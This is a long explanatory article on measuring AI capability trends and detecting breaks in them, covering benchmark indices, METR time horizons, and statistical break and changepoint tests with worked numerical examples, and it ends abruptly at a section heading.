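# Inflection points in AI progress: how changes in the growth rate are detected and how people perceive them

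## What an inflection point is, and what is being measured

In calculus, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction of its bend. The second derivative, which shows whether the slope is increasing or decreasing, changes sign there. In discussions of artificial intelligence, people use the phrase more loosely to mean any lasting change in the pace of progress, nearly always an acceleration. Whether such a change has happened is partly a statistical question, but the answer also depends on what people choose to measure and which scale they use for the vertical axis.

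AI researchers mostly use scores on single tests (benchmarks), an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and figures from model training.

### Four meanings of the term

At least four different events go by the name. Each invented series below contains one of them.

| Meaning | Invented series | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection in the strict sense | 2, 3, 6, 12, 24, 40, 52, 58, 61 | Gains grow until the step from 24 to 40, then shrink |
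| Break | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34 | A gain of 2 per period becomes a gain of 4 |
| Level shift | 10, 12, 14, 16, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 | One jump of 10, then gains of 2 again |
| Threshold | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 11, 35, 100 | A task goes from hopeless to routine |

The strict inflection point in the top row marks when progress begins to slow. Most people use the phrase to mean the reverse, a break where progress speeds up. The break contains no strict inflection point, because the series is straight on both sides of the corner and its second derivative never turns negative.

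Breaks and level shifts are easy to confuse when they have just happened. Suppose a series runs 10, 12, 14, 16, 26. The data so far can't show whether the series jumped once and will continue to 28 and 30, which would be a level shift, or has a steeper trend and will continue to 36 and 46, which would be a break. A dispute of this type arose in 2026 over the models of the AI company Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public releases alone are consistent with a single jump in capability, with the model Mythos, and otherwise the old pace of progress. He argues that this reading fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

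The threshold series deserves some suspicion because it makes an ability seem to appear suddenly even though the underlying skill improves at a steady pace. It comes from a made-up task with ten steps, all of which must go right. The chance of getting each step right rises from 20% to 100% in increments of 10 percentage points. The chance of getting all ten right is that number to the tenth power, which is about 3% when each step succeeds 70% of the time, 11% at 80%, and 35% at 90%.

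### Growth shapes and the vertical scale

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the series passes every finite number before month 24. No real quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic curve like this one can fit data only for a limited time. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, is nearly linear in the middle, and then flattens toward a ceiling.

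The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 curves upward on a linear scale because its gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, each doubling adds the same height, so the series forms a straight line. A series that grows linearly, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, appears to slow on a logarithmic scale because the step from 10 to 20 is a doubling, while the step from 30 to 40 is a rise of only a third.

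A change in the growth rate can therefore hide on one scale and stand out on the other. Take 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128, which doubles three times and then quadruples twice. The logarithmic heights are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, with a plain corner at 3. On an ordinary scale with room for 128, the first four points lie almost flat along the bottom and the whole thing looks like one smooth swoop. (People misread both kinds of chart, in ways that experimenters have studied.)

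A percentage score can have an inflection point even when the underlying growth rate is constant. If a model starts with one right answer for every sixteen wrong ones, and that ratio doubles every period, the ratio grows exponentially throughout. The percentage score goes 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89, 94. Its gains are largest on either side of 50% and then shrink. A logistic curve on a percentage scale always has an inflection at its midpoint, so that inflection is not evidence that research has sped up or slowed down.

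Smoothly stretching the axis can straighten or reverse a gentle bend in a curve, but it cannot remove a sharp corner. Real measurements are few and noisy, though, and with a dozen points the two may look alike.

### Single benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, usually the percentage correct. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes three regimes. Models far too weak for the test all score no better than chance, models far too strong for it all score close to 100%, and the score distinguishes between models only in the range between. Guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, so the floor can be above zero, and errors in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100%.

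A benchmark is saturated when the best models reach that ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. A single benchmark is therefore a poor way to detect a change of pace, because scores must slow down near the top however fast the models are improving, and the test is useless for comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2026.

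Charts of AI progress usually plot a frontier series, which is the best score any model has reached by each date. The series cannot fall, and it rises only when someone releases a record-breaking model, so it climbs in steps even if the research behind it advances smoothly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's way around saturation is to put many benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the model that Ho and colleagues set out:

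score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of an AI model and D is the difficulty of a benchmark, both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Each benchmark has a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve, so a benchmark with a steep slope saturates fast. With α at 1, a model two units above the benchmark scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 27%. The same calculation in reverse shows that models scoring 88% and 27% are three units apart.

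A least-squares fit estimates the unknowns C, D and α together from a table of benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap, much as chess ratings can rank two players who have never met but have opponents in common.

The fit does not determine a unique scale. Halving every C and D while doubling every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding the same number to every C and D. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope (α) of 1 and a difficulty (D) of 0, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and the absolute values meaningless by themselves. Gaps between models and changes in the trend's slope are informative.

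Those gaps are uncertain. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the Epoch AI analysis that dates a break to 2024, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. That interval is six points wide, and when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the measure described next. Epoch AI also refits the whole table whenever new results come in, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

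### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. Skilled professionals work through a set of software tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. (Where no usable human time exists, METR relies on an estimate.) The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a logistic curve relates success to length:

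p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and the fit gives h and β for each AI model separately. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon on the same curve as h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a two-hour 50% horizon and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. With a β of 0.5, its 80% horizon is 7.5 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

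A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent with that horizon has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always solved roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

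Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months in the original data and about four in later fits. METR found that an exponential curve fit better than a linear or hyperbolic one for models released up to March 2025. The later reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves to newer data and cannot determine which is best.

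The slope of METR's trend is considerably more certain than the individual models' time horizons. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for machines, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertain human times and found doubling times within 10% of the original in every variation, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler acknowledges that the doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals timed the harder tasks, and that the available data cannot settle the question.

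Although the horizon has no upper limit, this measure also saturates, because the task list is finite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

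With so few failures on long tasks, results on easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% success at a longer task length.

METR conceded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even an enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, and it came to label measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But open-ended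 work needs human judges. METR's staff had to score the evaluations that AI models designed for them, and found none useful.

### Training compute and log-perplexity

Two further series come from how models are made. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is an input, so a rise in it shows more effort but not necessarily more ability. Its growth rate has also changed. Kwa and colleagues recount that earlier researchers found compute growth sped up around 2010, with the start of the deep learning era.

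Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Log-perplexity is the average, over the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a log-perplexity of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. At a probability of one half, it would be 0.69. The measure has no fixed set of questions that a model could finish answering, but text is never wholly predictable, so log-perplexity must level off somewhere above zero. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published the record of its own models' log-perplexity in November 2026 and proposed the measure as a yardstick for pacing AI development.

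### Why index points have no natural unit

A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 5 degrees as at 25, but an ECI point, a doubling of the time horizon or a drop of 0.1 in log-perplexity may not represent the same amount of progress at every point on its scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) raises this objection to every measure in use in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. The ECI is designed to be linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but Lewis argues that this spacing depends on the choice of σ, the S-shaped function fitted to benchmark scores, and that other S-shaped functions fit just as well.

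He concedes that using a different function would not change the chart's overall shape. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day. If newer tests cover a wider or narrower range of ability than older ones, a change in the tests can appear in the index as a change in the models, unless every benchmark follows exactly the same curve.

Measuring tasks in minutes has the same problem, though it looks like a more objective unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting difficulty follow any rising curve in human time instead of a straight line in its logarithm. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier jump than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Models improving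 at a steady rate would therefore move quickly through the flat range and then appear to slow. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so the frontier crossed most of that range in the period to which Epoch AI dates its break. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, but some of any bend in the horizon chart around 2024 could come from using minutes to measure difficulty.

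The two best-known charts of AI progress look more different than they are. The ECI's frontier rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon curves sharply upward on a linear scale. Ho and colleagues found that a linear function of their capability score predicts the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Lewis concludes that the charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. He adds that if hours were the true measure of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it. Few people who have used both models would accept that, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic axis but does not prove that it is the right one.

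Slopes can be compared only between different times on the same scale. Even then, a line twice as steep in 2026 as in 2023 is evidence of faster progress only if a point on the scale represents about as much ability in both years.

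## Statistical tests for a change in trend

Even on a sound scale, a bend in a chart may be due to chance. Two straight lines always fit a series at least as well as one, because both can take the slope and intercept of the single line. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than errors in the scores would usually produce.

Suppose a series has scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 at times 0 to 6. It gains 1 per period up to time 3 and 2 per period after that. The best single line has a slope of 1.5, which is too steep for the first half and too shallow for the second. Its residuals, the gaps between the scores and the line, are 0.64, 0.14, −0.36, −0.86, −0.36, 0.14 and 0.64. They are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as usually happens when a straight line is fitted to an upward bend. The sum of their squares, called the residual sum of squares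 (RSS), is 1.86. Two lines that meet at time 3 fit the scores exactly, so their RSS is 0.

Real scores contain errors. Shifting the scores by 0.5, in the order up, down, down, up, down, up, down, gives the series 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 7.5, 8.5. The single line now has an RSS of 3.39. The noisy series is a fair test of the methods because the break built into the original series is still there.

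### A break at a known date

The oldest method, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, needs a date chosen in advance. It fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date, and compares the two fits. In the notation used here, the formula that Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives is

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [RSS₂ / (n − m)]

RSS₁ comes from the single line and RSS₂ from the two separate lines together. n is the number of observations, k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break (here 2, the intercept and the slope), and m is the number of coefficients in the larger model (here 4). The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the error variance. A large F means that the break improves the fit much more than an arbitrary extra coefficient would.

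In the noisy series, separate lines for times 0 to 3 and 4 to 6 have a combined RSS of 1.67, so F is (1.73/2) / (1.67/3), or 1.55. The usual critical value is 9.55, which F would exceed only 5% of the time if there were no break. Since 1.55 is below that, the test misses this break even when it is run at the true date.

The manual for the statistics program Stata describes the Chow test as a single regression. An indicator variable, 0 before the date being tested and 1 from then on, lets every coefficient shift, and the null hypothesis is that all the shifts are zero. Because the intercept can shift as well as the slope, a significant result may reflect a shift in level with no change in slope.

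### Searching for an unknown date

Usually nobody knows the date of a change beforehand. One method, which *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces to Richard Quandt in 1960, is to compute F at every possible date and keep the largest value. However, the largest of many F values is high even when nothing has changed. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the chance is lower than for independent tests, but still well above 5%.

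Donald Andrews worked out how high the largest value tends to go, which made the sup-F test (sup for supremum, the maximum) usable. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected critical values. The statistic in his table corresponds to k times F, and the 5% values are:

| Dates searched | One coefficient may change | Two may change |
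|---|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 50% of the sample | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

If the trend has not changed, a test statistic of 8.68 or higher occurs by chance about once in 300 tests at a single date chosen in advance, but once in 20 when researchers search for the highest value across the middle 70% of the sample. They usually leave out the first and last 15% of the observations because a line fitted to two or three points can match their random errors almost perfectly.

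These critical values assume a large sample, and an example in Hansen's lecture shows that this matters even with about 200 observations. In a forecasting model of US GDP, with quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, the largest statistic was 27, and the large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then used a bootstrap, in which a computer generates a thousand or more artificial series that resemble the data but contain no break, and repeats the whole search on each. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest statistic is at least as high as the real one. It came to 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

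*Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) reports that Andrews's critical values also perform poorly when the explanatory variables change slowly or the size of the errors varies over time. To correct for this, it uses a "wild" bootstrap, which creates artificial series by multiplying each observation's own residual by a random number, so that noisy stretches of the data stay noisy.

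### Hinge regression

Chow's two lines need not meet. If capability can't jump, it makes sense to force them together:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until time τ and then grows by c per period, so the slope is b before τ and b + c after it. For any fixed τ the model is an ordinary regression, so a computer can try many values of τ and keep the one with the lowest RSS. The table shows the result for the seven-point series, with the same pattern of errors at two sizes.

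| Size of errors | RSS, single line | RSS, hinge at 2 | RSS, hinge at 3 | RSS, hinge at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 2.07 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.39 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 1.96 |

With errors of 0.2, the evidence for a break is strong. The F statistic for a break at time 3 is 26.9, above the critical value of 7.71 that applies when the date is chosen in advance. Even so, the date is in doubt because a hinge at time 2 fits almost as well.

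With errors of 0.5, F at the true date is only 4.1. But the best fit is now at time 2, where F is 9.9, and anyone who picked that date from the chart and compared 9.9 with the critical value of 7.71 would report a significant break. A search over three dates needs a higher critical value. A simple and rather strict correction, which divides the 5% significance level among the three dates, raises it to 15.7, so the break is no longer significant. The estimated change is also too large with the hinge at time 2. The fitted slope more than triples, from 0.54 to 1.84, when the true slope only doubled. A finer search in steps of 0.1 moves the hinge further from the true date, to 1.4.

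*Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) provides a bootstrap test for the hinge and several ways to compute an interval for its position. The simplest method refits the hinge to thousands of artificial series, each made by adding randomly altered residuals to the fitted curve, and takes the range that holds the middle 90% of the estimates. In Hansen's simulations with the weakest kink, these intervals contained the true position 99% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so they were needlessly wide, and intervals from a close variant contained it only 33% of the time.

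Hansen recommends forming a confidence interval from every candidate position whose fit is not significantly worse than the best. With critical values from a bootstrap, these intervals contained the true position 87% to 91% of the time. On the noisy seven-point series, using the large-sample critical value instead would leave the true date, time 3, outside the 90% interval.

The resulting intervals are often wide. Hansen applied the method to the claim that US economic growth slows once government debt passes some share of GDP, using 218 years of data. The best estimate of that share was 44%, with a 90% interval from 31% to 70%, the highest value in the search. The test for any kink at all gave a p-value of 0.15. Hansen calls the result inconclusive because the test had only modest power to detect a kink of that size.

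A kink is harder to locate than a jump because the two lines are close together near the point where they meet. Halving the error in a kink's estimated position takes about four times as much data over the same range, compared with twice as much for a jump. Researchers who can't rule out a jump in AI capability need a model that allows for one, which makes a kink even harder to locate. According to *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019), if the true change is a kink but the model also allows a jump, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

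### Choosing by AIC or BIC

Many analysts skip the test and compare models with an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for each coefficient. With p fitted coefficients, the two common ones are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln(n)

AIC and BIC both favor the model with the lower value. A single line has two coefficients and a hinge has four, counting the break time τ. On the series with errors of 0.5, the AIC is −1.1 for the line and −5.8 for the hinge at time 2, and the BIC is −1.2 for the line and −6.0 for the hinge. Both criteria therefore correctly favor a model with a break, but the hinge they favor puts the break at the wrong time.

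That success deserves little credit, because neither formula was designed for seven observations. BIC penalizes each coefficient more than AIC does only when there are at least eight observations, so its reputation for strictness does not apply here. A standard small-sample correction to AIC adds 8 to the line's value and 60 to the hinge's, which reverses the choice by a wide margin. Counting τ as an ordinary coefficient is also questionable, because searching over dates gives the model more chances to fit noise than an ordinary coefficient would. Casini and Perron mention criteria built specifically for breaks.

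The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is common in work on AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses it to choose between a straight line and a line with one break. A BIC comparison does not produce a false alarm rate, so researchers have to estimate that rate by simulation.

### Several breaks

A series may change pace more than once. A method by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron fits a separate regression to each segment and looks for the set of break dates with the lowest total RSS. Trying every combination of dates is slow, so the computer calculates the RSS of each possible segment only once. A series of n points has at most n(n + 1)/2 segments, or 465 for 30 points. The computer then finds the best one-break fit to the data up to each point, uses those results to find the best two-break fits, and so on.

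Adding breaks always lowers the RSS, so the number of breaks has to be tested separately. A sequential test starts with no breaks and adds one at a time while the improvement is significant. Casini and Perron report that in simulations this finds the number of breaks more accurately than information criteria do, but sometimes stops too early. If a trend speeds up and later returns to its old pace, for example, a model with one break may fit little better than a model with none. They recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit such as five, and then using the sequential test to count the breaks.

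Researchers have to estimate the dates of multiple breaks in a linear trend together. In many other regressions, they can safely find the most prominent break first, split the data there and search each part, but Casini and Perron cite a proof that this method fails for linear trends.

### Data that arrive one point at a time

All of these tests analyze a finished series, but someone following AI progress sees one new model at a time and wants to detect a change of pace soon after it happens.

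The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method comes from factory quality control, where E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It adds up the amounts by which new observations exceed expectations, and raises an alarm when the total gets too high:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − d)

Here x is the latest gain, μ is the normal gain, and d is an allowance, usually half the change worth detecting, that keeps small deviations from adding up. In the exact seven-point series, the gains are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. With μ at 1 and d at 0.5, the sum stays at 0 through time 3 and then climbs to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. With an alarm threshold of 1.4, the test would report the break at time 6, three periods late. In the series with errors of 0.5, the sum reaches 1.5 at time 5 and falls back to 1.0 a period later, because one lucky score produced most of the rise. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

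Econometricians use a related test that adds up errors in one-step forecasts, re-estimating the trend as each observation arrives. The software company Estima notes that this version checks for changes in the model itself, while a companion test on squared errors checks for changes in the errors' variance. Casini and Perron are wary of CUSUM-type tests because methods that don't model the break explicitly can lose power as the break gets bigger. An unmodeled break inflates the estimate of the noise, so the break stands out less.

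Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate probabilities instead of a running sum. Their method tracks the run length, the time since the last change, and keeps a probability for every possible value. Each new observation leads to four steps:

1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new observation was, given only the data since that run began.
2. Multiply by the run length's current probability, so that runs that predicted well gain weight.
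3. Let each run continue with probability 1 − H or end with probability H, where H is the hazard, the assumed chance of a change in any one period.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose gains have long averaged 1, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that after a change the new average could be anything from 0 to 4. The next three gains are each exactly 2. With a hazard of 1 in 10, the probability that the pace has changed is 20% after the first gain, 63% after the second and 91% after the third. With a hazard of 1 in 50, the probabilities are 5%, 23% and 64%. The hazard is a judgment about how often AI progress changes pace, and with only a few data points the result depends heavily on it. Adams and MacKay had more data when they tried the method on 4,050 measurements from a well, three years of daily stock returns and more than a century of coal-mining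 disasters.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took a simpler approach to the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures how far a new record runs ahead of the earlier trend:

jump in years = (new record − last record) / (earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

If a record that had been rising by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, the increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a model that quadruples it one month after the last record is 13 months ahead of the trend.

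AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 trends without using a significance test. Its researchers chose the period and shape of each earlier trend by judgment, and calculated the average rate from the trend's first and last points. They reported jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at that rate, and called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from an established trend. They found ten robust jumps of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. Because the project went looking for jumps, its sample can't be used to estimate how common they are.

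The size of a jump depends heavily on the assumed curve. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it and was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and measured against that curve, the jump was only 11 to 13 years.

This measure suits level shifts but can easily miss a change in growth rate. In the seven-point series, if each period is a year, every score after time 3 is only one year ahead of the old pace, far below the ten-year cutoff. AI Impacts handles this with a rule that starts a new trend at the third point when a faster pace seems to have set in. Jumps and changes in growth rate also tend to occur together. Of 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts describes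 this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to watch for faster growth afterward.

### Looking for changes in acceleration

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes to detect a "jolt", a positive third derivative of capability, meaning that acceleration is itself increasing. Orban calls such growth superexponential, which is misleading because ordinary exponential growth also qualifies. The third derivative of e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive for any positive k, so a capability that doubles every seven months forever would count as jolting. Orban acknowledges that a jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, but keeps the third derivative as the criterion. Another quantity in the paper, C‴C/(C′C″), would be more informative because it equals 1 for an exponential curve, so estimates could be compared with that value.

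Noise is the bigger obstacle. With evenly spaced data, the nearest thing to a derivative is a difference between neighboring scores. The second difference is yₜ − 2yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂, and the third is yₜ − 3yₜ₋₁ + 3yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃. If the errors are independent with variance σ², their variances add up after multiplication by the squares of these coefficients:

- second difference: (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ²
- third difference: (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)σ² = 20σ²

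The typical error in a third difference is thus about 4.5 times the error in a single score. Estimating the third derivative means dividing that difference by the cube of the time between scores, so the error grows as the scores get closer together. If models come out twice as often, the error in the estimated derivative is eight times as large.

The exact seven-point series has second differences of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so the break is easy to see. Its third differences are 0, 1, −1, 0, which don't count as a jolt because a jolt requires a sustained positive value. With errors of 0.5, the second differences are 1, 1, −1, 2, −2 and the third differences are 0, −2, 3, −4, and the break can't be identified from either set.

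Orban's method first smooths the data by fitting low-degree polynomials to short stretches, then combines several signs of a jolt, including its shape and duration. Smoothing reduces noise, but it needs many points and blurs the bend the method is meant to detect. The detector did well on artificial series but made more mistakes as the noise grew. Orban did not test it on real AI data and says that suitable long series are not yet available.

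### Where AI data violate the assumptions

The textbook tests suppose a long series with independent errors of roughly constant size. Data on AI capability are different in almost every respect.

The series are short, and people usually most want to detect the latest break, which has the least evidence. Hansen warns in his lecture that sup-F tests have little power near the end of a sample. He describes an alternative, also by Andrews, that compares the last few residuals with every earlier run of the same length. With twelve earlier models and three new ones, there are only ten such runs, so the p-value can move only in steps of 0.1. Data can also be scarce before a break. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding benchmark, but warns that it had limited power to detect a break. It had only about a year of scores from before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem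 at length before they answer.

Release dates are irregular. A regression can handle this, but it gives more weight to years with many releases. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress. It prepared its data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One of the four draws a straight line between successive records instead of holding the score flat until the next release.

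A frontier series is also biased upward, because record scores are partly due to luck. Suppose several models are equally capable and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of two scores overstates their ability by 0.56 points on average, and the best of ten by 1.54. If companies start releasing more models, the frontier rises for a while even if no model is better than before. A lucky record also hides later models that are slightly better but score lower, so its error stays in the series until a higher score replaces it.

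Errors in neighboring scores are often correlated for other reasons too. Successive models may share a design or training data, and all of them are tested on the same benchmarks. If the correlation between neighboring errors is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance of an estimated slope in a long series is about three times what the usual formula gives. F values are too high by roughly the same factor.

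In the extreme case, errors never fade. Each new model builds on the last, so one lucky advance may raise every later result. Such a series is a random walk with an upward drift, and its trend can appear to break even if the drift never changes. It is hard to distinguish from a trend with real breaks, and *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests for doing so among the field's three main innovations. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope that are valid whether or not errors fade, but the theory behind them assumes large samples.

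Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are not equally reliable. In the data Epoch AI used to fit a 2024 break in trend, the uncertainty interval is 18 points wide for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and 5 points wide for o3, from 2025. If those widths reflect the size of the errors, a fit that weights scores by their precision would give o3 about 13 times as much weight as GPT-3.5, whereas ordinary least squares weights them equally. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with index scores from before 2023. The slope before a 2024 break depends heavily on those scores, so errors in them change the size of the apparent acceleration.

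A change in trend may not have a single date. Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations might be more continuous than their one-break model allows. A hinge regression fitted to a gradual curve will still put a corner somewhere along it, but the date of that corner has no particular meaning.

Finally, analysts usually choose the date of a suspected break after seeing the data. Someone who sees a chart bend in 2024, recalls that reasoning models arrived that year, and runs a Chow test at their release has already searched the dates by eye. The critical value for a date chosen in advance is then too low, as it was for the hinge at time 2. The analyst can use the higher sup-F critical value, preferably from a bootstrap, or fix the date now and test it on a series whose scores nobody has seen yet.

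## Simulations of detection, and rules that act on it

Simulations can measure how often a detection method fails on data like these. Researchers invent a history of AI progress in which they know whether and when the pace changed, generate benchmark scores from it, and count how often the method gets the history wrong.

### The Rosetta Stone simulations

Ho and colleagues ran such simulations for the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their simulated data, AI capability rises along a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises several times as fast. Benchmarks keep getting harder at the same pace before and after that date. The example settings have 30 benchmarks and 600 models, released at random dates over ten years. Before the break, capability rises by 0.35 a year, on the scale that puts GPT-5 at about 2.65. Each model's capability differs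 from the line by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each model has scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores below 5% or above 95%.

The detector works only from the remaining scores:

1. Estimate each model's capability from its scores.
2. Keep mainly the frontier models.
3. Fit a hinge regression to those models.
4. Divide the slope after the break by the slope before it, and report an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a cutoff.

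Ho and colleagues used a cutoff of 2 when they applied the detector to real scores, and the ratio was 1.95, just below it. The procedure does not test whether noise alone could have produced the ratio.

The detector found a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model followed the faster trend. Raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, even between a doubling and an eightfold rise. These figures are rough, partly because the paper's main text and appendix list different settings. One lists accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, and the other lists 2.5 and 5 times.

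The detector also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for closer study.

### What an alarm is worth

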